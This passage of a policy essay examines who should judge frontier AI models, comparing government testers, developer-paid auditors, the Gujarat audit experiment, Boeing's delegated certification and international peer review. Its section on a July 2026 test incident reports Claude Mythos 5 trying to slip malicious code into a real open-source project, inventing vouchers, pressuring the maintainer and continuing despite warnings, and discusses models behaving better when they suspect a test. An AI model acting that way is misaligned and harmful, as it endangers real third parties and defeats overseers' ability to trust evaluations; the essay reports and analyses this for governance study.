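The Cyberspace Administration has far more power, but for a different purpose. Companies must pass its security review before they offer many generative AI services to the Chinese public. The technical standard behind these reviews mostly covers banned political content, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 rules do not cover models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China. A regulator can therefore have the power to stop a release but give a foreign state little reassurance about biological weapons.

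### An outside test of OpenAI's rating

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI then released the model as its first to reach Critical.

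The UK's AI Security Institute tested that model and its successor on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network has stronger controls than the institute's earlier test networks, and nobody planted a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at "High", never broke in.

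The test is useful support for OpenAI's ratings, because it separated the older model from the newer ones at the same point as the ratings did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error had given the model a head start.

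Another tester, the security company Irregular, reached a less alarming conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI decides whether a well-protected network with nobody defending it counts as a "hardened target" under its own definition.

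This was also an easy case for the own-case rule. OpenAI had given its own models the worst rating on its scale, which a company does not usually do out of self-interest. The institute's result supported that rating and came after both models were already on sale. If OpenAI had rated the models High and the institute's result had supported a Critical rating, the case would have tested their relationship much better. The institute could have published its result, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to change the rating.

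The institute switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so its test also cannot show whether those safeguards are good enough. Yet the safeguards are the main reason OpenAI could give for releasing such a model. OpenAI says that in its own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as monitoring, would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

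The British government could still act on the result by warning the people such a model might attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

### When the test itself went wrong

Five months earlier, the institute had to explain its own conduct as well as a model's. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one.

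In the worst run, Mythos 5 detected that a machine on the test network sometimes contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It tried to insert malicious code into a real project there so that the machine would download it. It also invented people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and shut down the runs within an hour. It found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

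The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, conceded that the institute had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters, and that it had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task was impossible within the rules. Staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The report also describes the institute as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", but that judgment is better left to someone else.

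On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an assessment of the model's behaviour.

| | AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | Replays of the worst run, and 100 new simulated scenarios with eight models | Replays of the worst run, and the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 broke the limits |
| What it conceded | It lacked the training data to confirm why the model behaved this way | The model showed "a severe form of dishonesty", beyond anything in earlier incidents |
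| What counted in its own favour | The model kept attacking despite clear evidence that its target was real | The faulty instructions made honest success "very difficult, if not impossible" |
| Newer Claude models | They attacked less, perhaps because they suspected a test | They began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays |

Both used replays in which the model's actions could not reach the real internet. For the institute's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but it kept attacking in every sample.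 When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Anthropic's figures seem more encouraging, but only for the start of the attack. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in only 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that the developers were real. The two sets of results are consistent if Mythos 5 is fairly easy to deter at the start and very hard to stop later. Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers suggested a kind of "momentum"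 as an explanation.

The disagreement was about the newer models, which Anthropic sells. In the institute's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.1 only 0.3 per cent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the disagreement as being over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing them, so Järviniemi and colleagues declined to attribute the drop to better alignment. Their caution seems right, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would produce the same figures.

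The institute and Anthropic each reviewed their own conduct, but each also had a reason to scrutinize the other's. The institute looks better if the model was to blame, and Anthropic looks better if the exercise was badly designed. This resembles a panel with one partisan on each side, and it worked fairly well, because readers learn more from the two assessments together than from either alone.

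They also had a common interest in seeing outside testing continue, and they shared and discussed their findings before publishing them. No neutral party took part, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 had tried to deceive was not among the reviewers. The institute agreed to give METR the transcripts for an independent review, so METR could serve as the neutral party.

### The network and the states outside it

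Several governments have tried to make their testing less national by doing it together. In November 2024, an international network of AI institutes launched with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them, and Kenya was the only African member. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it met in Seoul in July 2026.

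Its joint exercise of July 2025 tried out ways to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise aimed to improve the methods, so it did not decide whether any company could release a model. Shared methods still help, because a state that knows how a test should work can tell when another state has run it badly.

Britain and the United States also test models together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. The finding may well be correct, but it also serves the commercial interests of American companies, and it came from two allied governments. An American developer would raise the same objection if two Chinese bodies published a ranking of Claude.

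Unequal access to models makes the position more lopsided. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It needed nobody's permission to test them, and a sceptic with enough computing power could repeat the work. A Chinese or Kenyan tester would need Anthropic's consent to examine Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

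Governments without a frontier developer have complained about who makes the rules for AI. In September 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. That month President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly that AI was concentrating knowledge in a few companies from even fewer countries. He called for intergovernmental rules that every state has a say in making.

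The two leading AI powers have taken different positions on international governance of AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that developing countries should have a greater voice in governing it. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

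Neither answer settles who should judge a particular model. A right to develop AI is of little use to a country that cannot afford to, and it does not let that country question a Chinese developer's test results. The American objection is serious against a world regulator, for the reasons Locke gave about kings, but much weaker against a request to send a witness to the tests, because a witness controls nothing. Kenya's place in the network is a small step towards having such a witness, but helping to improve a test does not entitle Kenya to see the results for a model that an American company is about to release.

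## Do outside auditors satisfy the rule if the company chooses and pays them?

A private auditor collects no tax from a frontier developer and does not answer to a minister who wants the developer's investment, but the developer often grants the auditor access and pays its fee. The auditor is judging another company's model, so it is not judging its own case, but it has a reason to please a company that may hire it again next year. Arbitrators also take fees from the parties they judge. But the two sides normally share that cost, so the money gives an arbitrator no reason to favor either one, while an auditor has only one client to please.

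### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

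1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

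The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed with the White House. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the standards that they will presumably check.

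Under the Accord, the company appoints its own auditor. The Accord does not specify which models, records or employees the auditor may see. The auditor reports to the board committee and has no duty to tell the government or the public. After a bad finding, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company need not delay a release in the meantime. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

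The board committee is a real safeguard with a precedent in financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and slightly more from other work for the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts the auditor checks, hires, pays and oversees a listed company's auditor.

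Having a committee that answers to shareholders hire the auditor makes more sense for financial accounts than for dangerous AI models. False accounts deceive shareholders, so the committee is acting for the people who would be hurt. When a company releases a dangerous model, most of the people at risk are outsiders, and shareholders profit from the release. The committee may be independent of the managers, but it is still part of the company being examined.

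### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from pollution control in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

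The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

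The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions during 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, Duflo and her colleagues changed four things at once.

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
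3. Staff from engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants.

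| | According to the auditors | According to the re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 67% | 62% |

The gap between the auditors' results and the re-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to 5. Under the old system, auditors had tended to invent readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, they reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the re-checks found 19 per cent in that range.

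In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. Better auditors taking the better-paid work therefore do not explain the change.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest reports probably led plants to clean up only where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

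Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, since auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as it began. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually have started to collude.

### What carries over to AI

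The comparison within audit firms is the most useful result for AI. It suggests that looking for honest auditors is the wrong remedy, because the same firm can be honest or dishonest depending on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work. English judges reached a similar view without an experiment, which is why they disqualify a judge who owns shares in a party to the case without asking about the judge's character.

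Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their work was fairly standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. A lottery among three or four qualified auditors would soon send each of them to every developer. They would learn the secrets of rival companies and would still need to stay on good terms with the same few clients.

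Re-checks work well for some AI tests and badly for others. The Gujarat auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings was reason for suspicion. A second team could repeat an automated test of a model in much the same way. But Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 rested partly on experts' opinions, and two honest panels of experts may disagree. An accuracy bonus could even do harm in such cases, because it would pay auditors to guess what the re-checkers would say.

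Central payment seems the easiest part to transfer, since it needs no new science, only a fund and somebody to run it. The regulator is the hardest part to do without. Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity, but an auditor under the White House Accord has no such regulator to back it. Even in Gujarat, more accurate audits changed little at plants that expected mild treatment.

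### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it has long let some of the manufacturers' own employees make findings on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, although the manufacturer paid them. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the FAA authorised a unit inside the company, and Boeing chose, paid and managed the unit's members.

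Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail much further than first planned, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about that test and did not tell the agency.

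MCAS responded to false sensor readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such pressure could affect even honest engineers, because delaying a certificate meant delaying a product for the people who set their salaries.

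Delegation was only part of the cause. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The officials they deceived were government employees and were not paid by Boeing. Independence would not have helped them much without a way to find out what Boeing was leaving out.

Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. Those employees may speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with them can face civil penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings on a critical system.

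Boeing still pays the engineers. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate against them by setting salaries and choosing whom to lay off temporarily. In 2019 the FAA took back responsibility for issuing the final certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing these certificates in alternate weeks.

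Brundage and colleagues conclude from the Boeing case that self-certification and delegated audits create dangerous conflicts of interest. Boeing's engineers, however, resemble the internal team in the Accord's second layer more than the outside auditor in its third. An outside auditor is safer because no manager at the developer can cut the auditor's salary, but the developer can still decline to renew the contract. For a small firm with one large client, that may be worse than a pay cut.

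### Two accounts of a good audit

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers in January 2026. They want auditors to check a company's safety claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They also want audits to cover the whole company, because an auditor who examined only the best-behaved public model might truthfully clear it while the company was using a riskier one internally.

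They propose four levels of assurance. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Mainly one system, tested from outside, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Parts of several systems' inner workings, decision records and staff | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
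| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | All the company's models and any process or decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if investment began soon. The fourth is meant to be good enough for a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat.

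The proposed independence rules are close to what a lawyer would ask for. Under them, a lead auditor should own no shares in the company and not depend heavily on its fees. People who move between developers and audit firms should wait before working on an audit. Auditors should choose their own methods and widen the inquiry if they find something worrying. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they should draw an unfavourable conclusion. An oversight body modelled on the one that inspects American accountants would inspect the auditors.

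The rule about fees would be difficult to keep. Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries, an auditor's independence is usually considered at risk when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. If an AI audit firm's only clients were the six signatories of the Accord, and it charged them equally, each would provide about 17 per cent of its income, which is over both limits. A firm with only two of them as clients would get half its income from each. Auditors could take on other work to reduce these shares, but consulting for the developers would create a new conflict.

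The rule that the company should not pay at all applies only from the third level up. At the first two levels, which companies can use soonest, the developer may still choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues know that this arrangement has caused trouble elsewhere and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire their auditors.

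There seems to be little reason to wait for the third level before setting up a central fund, because the fund doesn't need that level's new technology for tracking computing power and monitoring models continuously. If each of the six companies paid in $1 million a year, the fund could buy roughly one second-level audit for each. Brundage and colleagues hesitate to recommend a particular arrangement because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform, but they see promise in having insurers pay, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, that incentive stops at the limit of the policy. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion of damage loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

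The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a more modest view of outside assessment. In its report, assessors confirm a developer's tests by repeating or reviewing them, apply their own methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. The report's technical advice is good. For example, it recommends repeating tests whose results fall close to a threshold, and warns that reviewers who only read documents will learn how a safeguard should work rather than how it works in practice.

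But under the Forum's approach, the developer keeps most of the control. It brings in assessors when it thinks they would be most useful, decides how deep their assessment goes, and gives them "only the minimum information necessary". Some secrecy is reasonable, since an auditor who can copy a model's weights is a security risk. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors work in secure rooms or on monitored computers, which protects the secrets without letting the company decide which facts the auditor needs.

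The Frontier Model Forum's third kind of work is useful but not an audit. A biologist who helps a developer design a test for weapons risks is working for the developer, and should not later certify that the test was sound. Desai makes the same point about firms that help design the controls they review. The Forum lists independence of judgment among the marks of a good assessment, but leaves to future work the question of who should pay.

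A private auditor funded by someone other than the developer would still not be fully independent. As long as access to unreleased models is voluntary, the auditor depends on the developer's goodwill, just as the government institutes do.

### The auditors' own stake

People who argue for more auditing often belong to organisations that would do it. Desai, for example, runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and discloses this. Desai calls for standards and accreditation for auditors rather than a law requiring every developer to buy an audit, but stricter qualifications would still help firms that already hold them.

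Brundage and colleagues go further. They want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, and discuss a wider legal duty for frontier developers. The 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, which assess AI systems or other products and might win some of the auditing work. The authors were not writing on behalf of their employers, and many came from universities and policy institutes. Anyone can check the argument for audits against the record of Gujarat or Enron, so the authors' stake is no reason to reject it.

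The rule matters more in deciding who may become an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the organisations already evaluating AI should set up the accreditation programme. The college of physicians that jailed Thomas Bonham presumably knew a good deal about medicine, but it too was deciding who could compete with its own members. To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues want the separate oversight body to have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and the accreditation programme needs the same protection.

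### Who would choose the examiner under the three bills?

Congress could take the choice of examiner away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The government could then block a model even if an auditor hired by the company had given it a favourable report.

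The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest in taking the choice of examiner away from the developer, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. At Boeing, by contrast, the company's employees did the government's job. The government evaluators might grow too friendly with the engineers they see every day, but the developer could not cut their pay or replace them with a more lenient firm. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

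Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A private auditor could supply evidence, but neither the company nor anyone it paid would make the final decision. Under the Accord, a slow audit doesn't hurt the company, because it can release the model in the meantime. If the model had to wait for approval, the company would have a reason to hand over its evidence quickly, and the regulator would come under pressure to hurry.

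Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Even an entirely independent examiner might therefore have no official standard for judging a model. The company could then argue that its own risk threshold was as good as any other, and the regulator would have to decide case by case what counted as dangerous.

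All three bills would give the decisive power to the department that already houses CAISI. Americans who distrust a developer would then have an examiner that the developer did not hire, but people in other countries, such as Kenya, would still be relying on the developer's home government.

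## Can states or companies judge one another through peer review?

People in Kenya would have more reason to trust an American finding about an American model if other governments had examined how the Americans reached it. Governments already examine one another's records on money laundering, bribery, human rights and nuclear safety. Officials call this peer review, or mutual evaluation when the members of a body take turns being examined.

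In peer review, unlike self-assessment, someone else writes the verdict, but unlike a judge, the reviewer belongs to a state or company that will later face the same test. A French official who grades Japan's controls on money laundering gains nothing if Japan passes, so the official is not in Lord Cottenham's position. But France will be reviewed later, and it will be better off if generous grades have become normal. Reviewers also usually can't order anyone to act, so they report what they found and hope that others react.

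### Fifty-one grades for each country

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The other members suspended Russia in 2023. Nine regional bodies apply FATF's standards elsewhere, so peer reviews cover about 200 jurisdictions. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes the procedure, which takes up to 18 months.

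1. FATF's president picks a team from a pool of trained national experts. The country under review has no say in the choice.
2. The team spends about four months comparing the country's laws with FATF's 40 Recommendations. It rates the country on each one as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
3. The team visits the country to find out whether the laws work. The visit involves two weeks of interviews with officials and businesses, according to FinIntegrity, an organisation that works on illicit finance. The country has to prove that its system is effective, and the team grades it in 11 areas, from high to low.
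4. The team drafts its report. The country can comment and meet the assessors, and independent reviewers read the draft, but only the assessors decide the text and the proposed ratings.
5. All the members debate the report at one of FATF's three yearly meetings. They can overrule a rating only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote.
6. FATF publishes the report, usually about two months later, and then checks whether the country fixes the problems.

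The fifth round of these reviews began in 2024. The cycle now lasts six years, and a country has three years to fix its main failings before FATF may name it publicly, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's Fifth Round Procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*. FATF keeps a "grey list" of countries it is monitoring and a blacklist of the worst cases. At a meeting in October 2024, it took Senegal off the grey list and added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon, as The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary, marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring* reports. Before FATF takes a country off the list, it sends another team to check that the reforms are real, a step described in Silent Eight's guide for banks, *When the Assessors Come*.

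### Consensus minus one

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery relies more on governments and less on individual experts. It monitors a 1997 convention that requires countries to prosecute their own companies for bribing foreign officials. By 2024 the convention had 46 parties. According to OECD slides on the process, review is compulsory for all parties and every report is public.

Its reviews have shifted from examining a country's laws to examining whether the country enforces them, which is the focus of the fourth phase, launched in March 2016. Two countries lead each review. According to the OECD (2024), the group chose them in the first phase in consultation with the country under review, so that country had more influence than FATF allows. The lead countries then choose the experts. For a follow-up review of the United States, the OECD (2025) lists two officials each from Argentina and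 Britain, and two of its own staff. One British official came from the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes bribery, and the other from the Foreign Office, which also has to maintain good relations with the United States.

The OECD Working Group on Bribery does not give the country under review an overall grade. It makes recommendations and later records whether the country has carried them out. It adopts its reports by consensus minus one, so the country cannot veto the findings (OECD, *Working Group on Bribery*). The Permanent Court applied the same idea to Britain and Turkey in the Mosul opinion.

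Consensus minus one removes only the reviewed member's veto, so on paper any other member can still block a report on its friend. The default is the opposite at FATF, where the assessors' rating stands unless everyone else agrees to change it.

| Decision rule | Only the reviewed country objects | One ally objects too |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consensus | The finding fails | The finding fails |
| Consensus minus one (OECD) | The finding stands | The finding fails |
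| Consensus needed to overrule (FATF) | The rating stands | The rating stands |

In December 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into bribes that the arms company BAE Systems had allegedly paid to win Saudi contracts, citing national security. The Working Group examined Britain again and in October 2008 published a harsh report on its outdated bribery law, which Britain could not block under consensus minus one. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. British campaigners had wanted one for years, so the Working Group does not deserve all the credit, but it had publicly supported their case.

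### When the reviewed party keeps control

All 193 members of the United Nations go through the Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review about once every five years. Three states chosen by lot act as rapporteurs, but the state under review may ask for one of them to come from its own region and may have one replaced. Other governments then make recommendations at a three-and-a-half-hour meeting, often with only about a minute each to speak. The state announces which recommendations it "supports" and "notes" the rest. Nobody grades the state, and the review depends on the state attending, which the United States did not do for its own review in November 2025.

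The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, gives the reviewed state even more control over the evidence. Every three years each party writes a report on its own nuclear plants, answers written questions from other parties and presents the report to a group of them. The convention has no inspectors, and the debates are confidential. A state can face awkward questions at these meetings, but it receives no grade that outsiders could compare with those of other states.

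Nuclear operators have accepted far more intrusive reviews than their governments have. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff, together with engineers on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives hear one another's at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer charges more for a badly run plant.

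Operators accepted this because a second accident at any plant might have closed them all (hence the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*). They also wanted to avoid stricter federal rules. Most American utilities were then local monopolies, so a company could show its mistakes to another without losing customers to it.

Peer pressure alone did little to change the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO criticised for years. In March 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company's board that the company's management had failed, and the top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO is effective partly because everyone knows the regulator backs it.

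Operators elsewhere created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It reviews nearly all of the world's commercial reactors, also in confidence. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant was a member when a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011. WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews afterwards.

### Effects and favouritism

Studies of FATF find that its lists change what governments do. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime. She attributes this to banks and investors avoiding listed countries. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of capital into a country by 7.6 per cent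 of its GDP on average. FATF cannot fine anyone, so this penalty comes from the banks, and a bad grade on AI safety would not automatically have the same effect.

Countries have found it easier to change their laws than to improve their results. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. It also reported that 97 per cent of the countries it had assessed got one of the two lower grades for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering.

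For *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam about bribery, using a method that let managers admit to paying bribes without exposing themselves. They found that companies from the convention's member countries bribed less, relative to other foreign companies, after the tougher third phase of reviews began. This is good evidence because it measures companies' behavior rather than relying on government reports. Enforcement is still patchy. Transparency International, a campaign group, counted only two active enforcers among 47 exporting countries in 2022, the United States and Switzerland. In February 2025 President Trump paused American enforcement, and the other members could not prevent it.

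An industry scheme with no penalties may have no effect. American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with similar companies outside the programme and found that the members were reducing their pollution more slowly.

Politics affects the grading too. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments in the Universal Periodic Review went easier on their friends, but also took criticism from friends more seriously than the same criticism from rivals. So excluding every ally from a review would remove some bias but also make the review somewhat less influential.

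Bias can also make a review too harsh. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on FATF's grey list because of India's efforts. Pakistan took this as proof that the process was political. Pakistan's failings may still have been real, even though a rival had an interest in exposing them.

Powerful countries do get low ratings in peer reviews. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gave the United States the lowest possible rating on company ownership, because people could hide who owned a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to disclose their owners, and FATF raised the rating in March 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law. The low rating seems to have helped get the law passed, but once FATF had raised it, the United States had little reason to keep the law.

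### Trading leniency

Members who take turns reviewing one another can trade leniency. A reviewer who finds a serious problem may wonder whether the member under review will later be able to retaliate. If the body chooses reviewers by lottery, the chance of this depends mostly on the number of members.

| Members | Reviewers for each review | Chance that the member you grade helps to grade you next |
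|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 20% |
| 46 | 2 | 4% |

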